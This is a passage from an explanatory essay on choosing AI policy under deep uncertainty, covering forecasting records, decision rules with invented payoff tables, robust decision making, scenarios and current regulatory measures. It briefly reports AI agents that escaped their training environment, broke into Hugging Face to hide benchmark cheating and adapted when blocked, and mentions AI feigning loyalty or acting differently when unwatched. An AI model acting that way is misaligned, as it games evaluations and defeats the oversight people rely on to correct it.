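The comparison fits the causes of the break-in fairly well, since flawed test questions and shared equipment are mundane faults. It fits the idea of an unavoidable accident much less well. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet during training in May, seven weeks before the breach. Managers might have prevented the attack if they had acted on that sign. The agents also changed their plans when something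 blocked them, whereas the worm only repeated its programmed steps.

The break-in did moderate harm. People had long predicted this kind of problem, but it happened earlier and on a larger scale than one expert expected, partly because of ordinary lapses.

### Counting the surprises

Cases like the olympiad medal and the break-in are poor evidence that the future always surprises us, because people remember them for being surprising. Few people write essays about forecasts that came true on schedule, so anyone who counts only memorable surprises will conclude that forecasting is hopeless, however good it is. A fair count has to start from a list made in advance.

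Each edition of the annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The report's writers choose what to predict, though, so the score partly reflects how daring they were, and getting half right is a much better result for long shots than for near certainties.

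The tournament's 38 resolved questions are a better test, and individual forecasters did no better on them than a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributed this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Freddie deBoer's bet that the world will mostly carry on as it has therefore does well when every question counts equally, but a rule that is right 95 times in 100 is still a bad guide if the five misses matter more than the other 95 combined.

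The record gives little support to pessimism. Forecasters missed the harm from flattering chatbots but overestimated the threat to elections, and most of the surprises about AI's abilities were not harms. The tournament's forecasters underestimated the speed of progress, while *AI 2027* overestimated it. Errors in both directions are a reason to plan for a wide range of speeds and to revise the plan often. They are also a reason not to rely too heavily on agreement between rival camps, since both sides had accepted the joint statement's mistaken prediction about science.

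The record is much less useful for judging how much weight extinction deserves. None of these cases was close to a utopia or a catastrophe, and a record kept by survivors could never include extinction. Among the tournament's participants, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk, so the results give no reason to trust the worried forecasters over the unworried ones, or the reverse. The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

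## Rules for choosing when probabilities are unclear

Past forecasts don't show how likely the extreme outcomes of AI are, and governments have to choose policies before anyone finds out. Researchers call this deep uncertainty. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo et al., 2025) quotes the standard definition, by Robert Lempert of the American research organization RAND and his colleagues. Uncertainty is deep when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how probable its possible states are, or how good or bad the outcomes would be.

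Any one of these problems is enough, and AI has all three. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about how technology changes society. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from about zero to 95%. A future that most living people would welcome has almost no value on Forethought's scale.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) uses a narrower term, Knightian uncertainty, for cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no basis for giving them probabilities. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could be pressed to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer. Sunstein thinks such cases are rare because officials can usually give at least a range, such as between 1% and 5%. They still need a rule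 for choosing when the range is too wide to settle the decision.

### One choice under three rules

Suppose a government has three options. It can address only ordinary harms, such as fraud and discrimination. It can severely restrict the development of advanced AI. Or it can prepare broadly and adopt stronger measures if agreed warning signs, or triggers, appear. AI may then bring modest change, a transformation that people handle well, or a loss of human control.

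The table gives an invented value for each policy in each future, with the regret in parentheses. Regret is the gap between a policy's value in a given future and the value of the best available policy in that future.

| Policy | Modest change | Transformation handled well | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harms only | 10 (0) | 50 (0) | −100 (80) |
| Severe restriction | 2 (8) | 10 (40) | −20 (0) |
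| Broad preparation with triggers | 8 (2) | 40 (10) | −50 (30) |

If AI brings only modest change, for instance, the best policy achieves 10 and severe restriction achieves 2, so restriction's regret is 8. In a loss of control, its regret is 0 because its result of −20 is the best of any policy.

Under the first rule, the government chooses the policy with the highest expected value. Under maximin, short for "maximize the minimum", it chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, it chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. The next table applies all three rules, with the probabilities in the same order as the futures above.

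| Policy | Expected value at 60/35/5 | Expected value at 50/25/25 | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harms only | **18.5** | −7.5 | −100 | 80 |
| Severe restriction | 3.7 | −1.5 | **−20** | 40 |
| Broad preparation with triggers | 16.3 | **1.5** | −50 | **30** |

Each policy is best under some rule. Dealing only with ordinary harms, which is close to a middle focus, has the highest expected value if the chance of losing control is 5%, and preparation has the highest if it is 25%. Restriction is best under maximin, and preparation is best under minimax regret.

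Expected value requires probabilities, but they need not be exact. If the probabilities of modest change and a good transformation stay in a ratio of 60 to 35, dealing only with ordinary harms is best when the chance of losing control is below about 9%. Preparation is best between about 9% and 33%, and restriction is best above that. The government therefore only needs to know which range the true figure is in. Sunstein recommends this reasoning, called breakeven analysis, when the uncertainty has limits. For example, if a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits lie. Breakeven analysis doesn't help a government that can say only that the chance of losing control is between 1% and 40%.

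Some analysts would then use the principle of indifference, which gives every future the same probability. With one third each, preparation is best. But the result depends on how people divide up the futures. If they split the well-handled transformation into five versions, there would be seven futures with one seventh each, and dealing with ordinary harms only would come out slightly ahead, even though nothing about AI had changed.

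Maximin avoids probabilities, but it ignores almost everything in the table. A government following it would still choose restriction if restriction were worth −19 in both of the other futures, because restriction's worst outcome would still be −20.

Minimax regret counts missed benefits as well as harm. Restriction loses under this rule because it would give up 40 points in a good transformation. The rule's weakness is that a policy nobody would adopt can change the result. Suppose someone proposes all-out acceleration, worth 12 in modest change, 130 in a good transformation and −300 in a loss of control. Its largest regret is 280, so the government rejects it. But the proposal increases the best possible result in a good transformation from 50 to 130, which raises the largest regret of preparation to 90 and of restriction to 120. The largest regret of the ordinary-harms-only policy stays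 at 80, so the government would switch from preparation to that policy because of a proposal it had just rejected.

Maximin and minimax regret give the same answer whether the chance of a loss of control is one in two or one in a billion. They also cover only the futures in the table, so an unknown problem worse than any of those could reverse either result. Any rule that compares only listed outcomes has this limitation.

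### When the worst case should decide

The best-known argument for focusing on the worst case is the precautionary principle. Its milder form is that uncertainty about a serious danger is no reason to delay protecting against it, while its stronger form treats the uncertainty itself as a reason to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to past cases in which people ignored early warnings and suffered for it. According to the same entry, critics mainly complain that the principle gives no guidance, adds nothing to ordinary decision-making, and is irrational.

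The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to answer such complaints in 2006 by limiting the principle to cases where maximin makes sense. In his example, a person gets either $100 or a bullet from the first option, and either $50 or a slap on the wrist from the second. They might choose the first if they knew that the bullet was extremely unlikely, but would be wise to choose the second if they knew nothing about the probabilities.

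Gardiner took his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. People should use maximin if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the danger must be realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

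AI plausibly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and many people would say it meets the one about probabilities. But it's hard to argue that people care little about the gains. In the invented table, a government that chose restriction over preparation would give up 30 points in a good transformation. Sunstein also objects that a policy eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice very large gains in money, health and safety. He calls such gains "miracles" and points out that their probabilities may be as unclear as the disasters'.

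Whether a danger is realistic is also a matter of judgment, and that judgment can later look wrong. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops, like climate change, were a good case for applying maximin. Sunstein says the crop example now looks badly out of date, and that strict regulation could have deprived very poor people of cheap food.

Sunstein's older and broader criticism, in *The Paralyzing Principle*, is that precautions create risks of their own. Most decisions carry risks on all sides, he argued, so anyone who tried to guard against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. The invented table leaves out this problem because it assumes that restriction works. Suppose a ban might collapse and leave a secret military project in the lead, an outcome worth −120. If the other two policies avoided that danger, restriction would have the worst worst case of the three, and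 maximin would favor preparation.

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) proposes "wide viewscreens" as a remedy, meaning that regulators should look at every risk a policy affects, not just the one it is meant to reduce. This supports a full-range focus, and it counts against people who consider only extinction as much as against those who leave it out.

Sunstein doesn't reject maximin entirely, though. In *Laws of Fear*, he calls it appealing under uncertainty, especially when the possible outcomes are extremely bad. In 2024 he also defended it against the common objection that it requires infinite risk aversion. The objection involves comparing a near-certain prize with a tiny chance of disaster, but people under Knightian uncertainty don't have those probabilities.

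Economists such as Milton Friedman deny that anyone is ever in that state, because people's choices imply probabilities. On this view, a government that chose restriction over preparation in the invented example would be acting as if the chance of losing control were above about 33%, and it might as well defend that number openly. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers that imply probabilities. This doesn't show that the dogs have good grounds for those probabilities, and governments may have no better grounds for theirs. Working out the implied figure can still be useful, because an official who learns that a favorite policy makes sense only if the chance is above 33% may decide that the evidence doesn't support so high a probability.

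Sunstein wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without probabilities. In the example, moving from addressing only ordinary harms to preparation improves the worst outcome by 50 points, but lowers the outcome by 2 points under modest change or 10 under a good transformation. Going further to restriction improves the worst outcome by another 30 points, but lowers the other two by a further 6 and 30. Most people would find the move to preparation easier to justify than the move to restriction.

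A government can also give the worst case extra weight without letting it decide everything, as *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) recommends. One simple way is to take a weighted average of a policy's expected value and its worst outcome. At the 60/35/5 probabilities, preparation comes out best if the worst outcome gets between about 4% and 30% of the weight. Below that range, the ordinary-harms-only policy is best, and above it, restriction is. People would still have to agree on the weight, but they might find that easier than agreeing on one of the extreme rules.

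*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, doubts that any single rule captures what careful people do. Its example is navigation, which uses various precautionary practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong. Analysts of deep uncertainty have developed a precautionary practice for policy.

### Testing a policy until it fails

In the spring of 1982, a British fleet spent about two months sailing to the South Atlantic to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. RAND analysts who distrusted computer simulations of combat challenged colleagues who favored them to predict how the war would go. The supporters declined, saying their models were meant to provide insight rather than predictions. The skeptics questioned the value of insight from models whose predictions nobody could trust.

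Robust decision making, a method that Lempert and others developed at RAND, is one way to choose when probabilities are unclear. A model that can't predict a war may still show what would make a particular plan fail. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the aim as making better decisions, not better predictions, and warns that relying on predictions can be dangerous.

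Analysts start with a proposed policy, a list of goals, and a list of unknowns. They then run a model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the unknown quantities each time, and record whether the policy meets its goals. Next they look for what the failures have in common, a step called scenario discovery. Torres Lahoz and colleagues give the example of a city that lowers bus and train fares so that more people can travel. The policy might succeed in most simulated futures but fail in those where people's incomes fall. Finally, the planners revise the policy to address that weakness, perhaps by tying fares to incomes, and test it again.

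For AI, the planners might start with the policy of preparing broadly and adding stronger measures after a warning. Suppose this policy fails mostly in futures where a dangerous system appears within a year of the first warning, because passing a law takes 18 months. The planners could then propose passing the law in advance, to take effect when the warning comes. The next round of tests might show that this version fails when a false warning leaves restrictions in force for years, so the planners would add an expiry date.

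People can take part in this process without first agreeing about the future. A skeptic and a pessimist may assign very different probabilities to a dangerous system appearing within a year, but still agree that the policy would fail if one appeared. They may also agree to fix the weakness if that costs little.

An early study used the method to compare carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. Its model had 30 uncertain inputs, and the analysts selected 1,611 futures that were as varied as possible. The combination of taxes and subsidies was the most robust policy. In every future, the model correctly reproduced the broad course of the world economy from 1950 to 2000, but projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. Fitting the past therefore does not make a forecast reliable.

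The method still requires judgment. Analysts decide which futures to simulate, and a count of simulated futures is not a probability. Someone also has to choose a test of success, and different tests, such as minimax regret or acceptable results in as many futures as possible, can favor different policies.

### A climate policy that removed the worst cases

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, July 2026) applied minimax regret to climate policy using 100 models of the climate and the economy, built from published parts. The models combined five projections of population, growth and emissions with two climate models, five estimates of the damage from warming, and different assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions.

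Rennels and colleagues found the best policy for each of 100 models, then calculated the regret of each of these candidate policies in every model, for 10,000 combinations. The robust policy was the one with the smallest maximum regret. It cut net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050, while about 80% of the candidates took longer and 30% took until after 2100. They also found the policy with the highest expected value when all the models were given equal probability. That policy reached zero nearly thirty years later than the robust one.

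| | Average peak warming | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 policies in all 100 worlds | 2.6°C | 1.8 to 5°C |
| The robust policy in all 100 worlds | 2.2°C | 1.8 to 2.6°C |

The robust policy lowered average peak warming by only 0.4°C, but the highest figure fell from 5°C to 2.6°C. Comparing only the averages would miss most of the benefit. Both ranges understate the uncertainty, because each figure is an average over many runs of one model world. The comparison group also includes policies designed for very optimistic worlds, so the improvement over a sensible compromise would probably be smaller.

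The rule favored fast cuts because emitting too much carbon led to larger regrets than emitting too little. When a policy emitted about 500 billion tons more than was best for the world it was tested in, the average regret was about four times as high, and the maximum regret about fifteen times as high, as when it emitted 500 billion tons too little. The largest regrets came from worlds in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Economists still dispute whether warming has this effect.

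Minimax regret always gives this much influence to the most extreme model in the set, so Rennels and colleagues also looked for the policy with the smallest average regret. The two policies were nearly identical until 2050, which suggests that the case for fast early cuts doesn't depend on a single extreme model. The study is also limited because its policies can't change as people learn more and its models leave out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Rennels and colleagues also had far fewer models of the cost of cutting emissions than of the damage from warming, so they tested the risk of cutting too quickly less thoroughly than the risk of cutting too slowly.

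In the study's climate models, cutting emissions too fast causes less regret than cutting them too slowly. The result doesn't show that caution always causes less regret, so it may not apply to AI. Delaying AI could lead to many deaths if it held up new cures, and nobody has compared the harm from delaying too long with the harm from moving too fast.

### Why nobody can repeat the study for AI

Climate analysts can build 100 models because they agree on much of what goes into one. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, sets out the equations of DICE, the best-known model, which William Nordhaus created. One of them gives the world's carbon emissions in a given year:

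emissions = σ × (1 − μ) × Y + emissions from land use

Here Y is the world's economic output before climate damage, σ is the carbon that each unit of output would release without climate policy, and μ is the share of those emissions that policy prevents. Further equations calculate the carbon in the air from emissions, warming from that carbon, and lost output from warming. Researchers can check several of these links against measurements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

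Much is still uncertain. Martin Weitzman, who proved the dismal theorem, thought the standard damage formula gave an implausibly low figure for 6°C of warming, and proposed changing it so that such warming would destroy half of economic output. Cai also reports a study of five tipping points that can trigger one another. Including them made the estimated harm from an extra ton of carbon nearly eight times as high.

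AI has no counterpart to most of these equations. People can measure the computing power that goes into a system, but no accepted formula gives the resulting chance that the system escapes control, or how much a given law would reduce that chance. Control, unlike temperature, also has no agreed unit. An analyst could still invent such formulas and vary them thousands of times, which might reveal weaknesses in a policy. But the futures in which the policy failed would depend on the analyst's assumptions much more than they do in climate research.

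Fewer people check those assumptions, too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, notes that small teams build the influential models of AI progress and that no outsiders review them systematically, whereas large communities of experts have developed climate models over decades. The study calls for independent researchers to repeat the calculations in the models of AI progress and look for ways they fail.

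### Scenarios for AI

Planners who have no trustworthy model of the future can write a few detailed stories about it and check a policy against each one. In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five such scenarios, each with two endings, in *Advanced AI*. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) arranged them by how fast AI improves and how far a few developers control the most advanced systems. They chose the scenarios by consulting experts and working systematically through combinations of assumptions, and they gave no probabilities.

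In the scenario called Plateau, AI developers run short of good training data, and progress slows. In one ending, "A bright winter", an enormous last attempt to build a better system fails. Investment collapses, but people keep the cheap and useful tools they already have and gradually get used to them. In the other ending, "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt succeeds. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and within months others remove its safeguards. Hackers then use it to cripple shops, transport companies and local governments.

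In Big AI, a few American companies dominate and governments may become unable to challenge them. In Take-off, AI systems take over their own development and either bring material abundance or turn out to have only pretended to serve humanity. The remaining scenarios deal with rivalry and cooperation between countries.

Someone could use these stories to test a policy of letting companies release powerful models openly. The policy does well in "A bright winter", where it keeps prices low, and badly in "Decentralised mayhem". Banning open models doesn't solve the problem, because in "Big AI" the limits on them help a few companies become more dominant. Openness would be safer if businesses and public services had strong defenses against hackers, as *The future of AI*, the online edition of the Centre for Future Generations' study, also concludes.

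The two endings of Plateau also show that a moderate forecast for the technology doesn't guarantee a moderate outcome for society. The Centre for Future Generations goes further and claims that no scenario is business as usual, because even today's AI would change work and culture if people adopted it widely. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept that and still object to the pace of change in most scenarios.

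Scenarios have weaknesses that a table of numbers doesn't. Vivid detail makes a scenario more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true. Readers may also treat the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios as equally probable, though the Centre chose them partly to provoke thought. Scenarios also date quickly. One of the five, Plateau, described AI as still struggling with basic reasoning in 2026, but that year AI systems solved long-open problems in mathematics. Progress could still level off, but at a much higher level than Plateau assumed.

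Sarma and colleagues, who studied predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), recommend treating forecasts like scenarios. They define AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Large language models wrote most of the study's first draft, which the researchers directed, checked and revised. Sarma and colleagues point out that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because the war is plausible, would matter a great deal and would be hard to handle without preparation. The researchers think governments should approach AGI the same way.

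Sarma and colleagues also consider the popular argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. If AGI arrived late, a government that had prepared early would still have useful experts and testing laboratories. But preparing too much takes money away from present problems, and badly designed rules can prevent useful inventions, a loss that is easy to overlook because nobody can count inventions that were never made. They add that people could use the argument to justify almost any amount of spending on safety. They propose prioritizing measures that are useful whether AGI comes soon, late or by an unexpected route.

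The timing of other measures should depend on the evidence. Governments should consider security measures as soon as a system shows a dangerous ability in tests, without waiting for the company to sell it. Help for workers can depend on what happens to jobs and wages, but governments need to set up the programs in advance because that takes years. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

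Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing a software project lasting several weeks without help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one of them led to a dramatic change in policy. People also disagree about what a milestone means when it happens. This caution is reasonable, but it weakens the case for choosing the events in advance, because it leaves governments free to ignore them when they occur.

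Sarma and colleagues' most serious warning is that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some heads of leading AI companies expect. They conclude that governments should start at once on whatever they can do quickly, and should base security policy on the earlier of the plausible dates.

In the invented table, preparation was worth −50 in a loss of control, on the assumption that the triggers would give the government time to act. If the stronger measures came too late and the result was −90, preparation's largest regret would rise from 30 to 70, and minimax regret would favor severe restriction. At a 25% chance of losing control, preparation would also have the lowest expected value of the three policies. Minimax regret favors preparation only if its value in a loss of control stays above −60, so a government that relies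 on triggers needs to know how long it would take to respond to one.

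## Policies that help across the range and policies that trade one part against another

A government doesn't need a decision rule to adopt a policy that helps in every plausible future. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* present very different views of AI's long-run future, but their joint statement, published in Asterisk in November 2025, lists several such policies.

### What both camps accept

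They want the law to require developers of the most advanced systems to disclose their safety measures. Developers would also publish detailed reports on why they think a system is safe, and independent auditors would test it both during training and at the end. Employees who report dangers would get stronger legal protection. Outside researchers would get a safe harbor, so companies could not punish them for testing products in good faith.

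These measures help in mild futures because ordinary faults are easy to hide or overlook. An outside auditor might have noticed that Epic's tool for predicting sepsis was relying on doctors' prescriptions. In an extreme future, the same auditor might be the first outsider to see that a model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. An employee could report a biased insurance model or a hidden research project.

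Both camps also want governments to hire people who understand AI. These officials could test models for abilities that threaten national security and organize defenses that AI companies can't provide themselves, such as repairs to a power company's software. They would be useful even if AI only spread slowly through the economy, because governments need staff who can judge whether their own AI tools work. New York City, for example, released a chatbot whose advice would have led businesses to break the law.

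Secret AI self-improvement is a concern mainly in extreme futures. OpenAI and Anthropic openly plan to automate their own research. *AI 2027* predicts that this will cause a rapid jump in capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data to hold it back. Both agree that a secret jump would be dangerous, and that companies should tell the public about capability trends, safety incidents and their methods for controlling models. Even if no jump comes, these disclosures will have informed the public about safety incidents.

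The joint statement also recommends researching alignment and not giving current AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. But *AI 2027* treats alignment as essential for very capable systems, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on outside controls, so the two camps could agree on every recommendation and still divide a budget very differently.

Agreement has not led to much legislation either. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, audits or safe harbors, even though both camps support them.

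### Four kinds of resilience

In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main defense against catastrophe. They sort the policies that build it into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labor markets;
- building the capacity to respond, through research, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI;
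- direct protections, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of accidents, and help for defenders who want to use AI;
- spreading power, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they would help whatever happens with AI. A free press, for example, is also useful during a pandemic or a financial crisis. The fourth group would help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these policies cautiously for now and be ready to change course.

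"No regret" is a slight exaggeration, because money spent on an early-warning system can't also pay for schools. Some of the direct protections could also backfire in an extreme future. An AI agent with deep access to a power company's network can find flaws before attackers do, but it could also misuse that access. If agents were as hard to contain as those that broke into Hugging Face, the company would want to limit its defensive tools to the access each job required.

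Resilience relies mostly on defenses outside the AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor use phishing to explain why. In phishing, a criminal's email tricks someone into revealing a password. The criminal might ask a model to summarize an employee's public posts, then write a persuasive message. Each request looks innocent, and the model has no information about whether the message is for fraud or marketing. Email filters and safer browsers work better because they can stop the attack when it reaches its target, whoever or whatever wrote the message. They would also offer some protection against a misaligned system that used the same tricks.

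### Spreading power or containing it

Policies about who may hold powerful AI can reduce one danger while increasing another. Spreading the technology widely helps if the main danger is that companies, governments or criminals will use AI against other people. Small firms can then compete with large ones, researchers can study the models, and defenders get the same tools as attackers. But if the main danger is a system that nobody can control, every additional developer is another chance for something to go wrong, and governments would want to limit development to a few closely watched laboratories.

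Restrictive policies include licenses for building powerful models, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and think it would make most risks worse. With fewer companies in the market, many products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. Computer worms spread easily in the 2000s for a similar reason, because so many people used Microsoft Windows. Only the AI companies' employees would have the access needed for some safety research. The restrictions could also collapse suddenly if someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one.

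These objections are strong if superintelligence is unlikely or far off, but weaker if it could come soon, because limits that last only a few years might cover the most dangerous period. Narayanan and Kapoor are ready to change course, but it is harder to move from openness to restriction than the other way. A government can repeal a license requirement, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

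Politicians often compromise in a dispute like this. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is healthy for research funding, which can pay for work on both camps' questions, but unlikely to work for the spread of powerful models. In an invented example of how it could fail, the partial limits in the table require licenses for the largest new models but let anyone release last year's.

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If someone builds a superintelligence |
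|---|---|---|
| Open release | 10 | −100 |
| Partial limits | −5 | −90 |
| Tight limits | −10 | −40 |

Open release has the highest expected value if the chance of superintelligence is below 25%, and tight limits do if it is above 25%. Partial limits are never the best choice. They protect large companies from competition almost as much as tight limits do, but they do very little to contain AI, since one uncontrolled system may be enough to cause a disaster.

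Compromises over timing look more promising. A developer can give a new model to defenders a few months before everyone else gets it, as Anthropic did for selected organizations through Project Glasswing. This delays open access but does not end it. Kapoor and Narayanan consider such efforts important but insufficient, because many schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended and openly released models catch up within months.

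### Whether AI justifies extraordinary measures

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) called Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology essay one of the wisest pieces on AI and thought the state of the economy supported their view. Three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and pay were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. But Thompson doubted that the comparison with earlier inventions would hold if AI began to improve itself, writing that cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses.

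According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson bases the case on examples of AI's dangers in hacking and biology, and on the expectation that AI will soon become dangerous in many other fields. AI models develop new abilities that their developers didn't plan or even know about. Thompson concluded that governments may need extraordinary powers to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

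Kapoor and Narayanan answered that an intervention can be extraordinary in three ways: it can restrict people before anyone has shown harm, restrict people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. The more of these it does, the stronger the case for it must be.

They then looked at what extraordinary measures had required in the past. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium. They argued that AI has no such bottleneck and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government determined to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to keep adding controls, eventually over what researchers may publish.

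Encryption is their example of an overreaction. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, wanted a way to read all private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that software tools have for years been far better than people at finding certain security flaws. Anyone could download these tools, yet they mainly helped defenders, who could run them on their own systems with full access. Still, 15-year-olds could take down major websites in the early days of the internet, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the arrival of AI to go smoothly either. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security tests in hospitals, schools and power grids,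 and to reward people who report flaws there.

On biology, they replied that an attacker needs more than information. They must also buy materials, get access to special equipment and learn practical skills that are hard to pick up from text. Governments can intervene at those points by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

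The answer on hacking is better supported than the one on biology. Software defenders have survived many attacks and learned from each, and they can often release a fix within days. A new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, so a society can't rely on recovering from an engineered pandemic as it would from a computer worm. Screening DNA orders is worthwhile either way, but it has to work nearly every time. Thompson may therefore be right that the most dangerous biological abilities justify limits on the models themselves.

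Both sides wrote before July 2026, mostly about models that companies sell. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. Outside auditors with access during training might have stopped them, and both sides had already agreed on such auditors.

Kapoor and Narayanan also explained why governments neglect resilience. It needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of this, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Their recent example was the government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude for at least some of their work. In an interview published by Persuasion, Yascha Mounk called the decision extraordinary because the government usually reserves the label for companies like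 China's Huawei.

### Who may impose a restriction, and who may impose a risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of beliefs people can reasonably reject, and this principle has had political effects. When California's legislature considered an AI safety bill in 2024, some companies opposed it out of self-interest. But Narayanan and Kapoor report that many scholars also opposed it, because they thought the government was exceeding its authority based on premises the scholars did not share. Anthropic's Amodei, who is far more worried about AI, accepts part of this objection. He wrote in January 2026 that regulation can coerce people who are skeptical of the risks and may turn out to be right, so governments should intervene as surgically as possible.

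But the principle can also support the opposite conclusion. A company that builds a system with some chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on people who have not agreed to it, and many of them could reasonably reject the company's belief that the system is safe. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* bases this argument on company law. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, even if their company does far more damage. The state grants them this privilege on the assumption that insurance or compensation can cover the harm to others. Nobody could compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, so the law would have to prevent it through licenses, independent tests and the power to stop a project. The article also cites Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

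This argument shows that doing nothing also needs a justification, but not which side should bear the burden of proof. Governments already make nuclear power station builders and drug makers demonstrate safety before they start. Those regulators can use measured failure rates and clinical trials, while an AI regulator would rely on disputed judgment. If the AI regulator demanded proof that the risk was close to zero, no developer could provide it, and the license system would amount to a ban.

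People who disagree about the probability may still accept a decision if they accept how it was made. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, proposes that scientists estimate the likely benefits and risks of a proposed system, and that a political process involving citizens decide how much risk is tolerable. Nobody anywhere would be allowed to build superintelligence, or even a system about as capable as people, until such a process had approved it. The report followed a workshop that the Canadian government's Privy Council Office co-hosted in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. It recommends preparing for the whole range of outcomes, from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence beyond human control.

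A ban that a legislature passed after public debate would restrict people in advance, including many who would never cause harm, but it would not bypass democratic government. An emergency order with the same content would bypass democratic government too, and so would fail all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's tests.

### Which outcomes current measures address

The table sorts some prominent measures by the outcomes they are mainly meant to influence.

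| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outcomes it mainly addresses | Possible cost in other futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act, rules on high-risk uses | Enacted | Unfair or mistaken decisions about people | Slower spread of useful tools |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Hacking, weapons and loss of control | Small |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Loss of control, weapons, and harm to civil liberties and competition | Later release of new models |
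| Amodei's five principles | Proposed | Dangers from rapid self-improvement and misuse | Later arrival of benefits |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | Extinction or loss of human power | Loss of whatever good superintelligence could do |

The European rules come closest to focusing on the middle of the range. They depend on what people use an AI system for. Narayanan and Kapoor generally approve of regulating use instead of development, but they object to categories so broad that a tool for turning scanned forms into text could count as high-risk.

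President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee this work. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump said the companies should police themselves. The controls concern catastrophes and break-ins, so they do little about discrimination or lost jobs.

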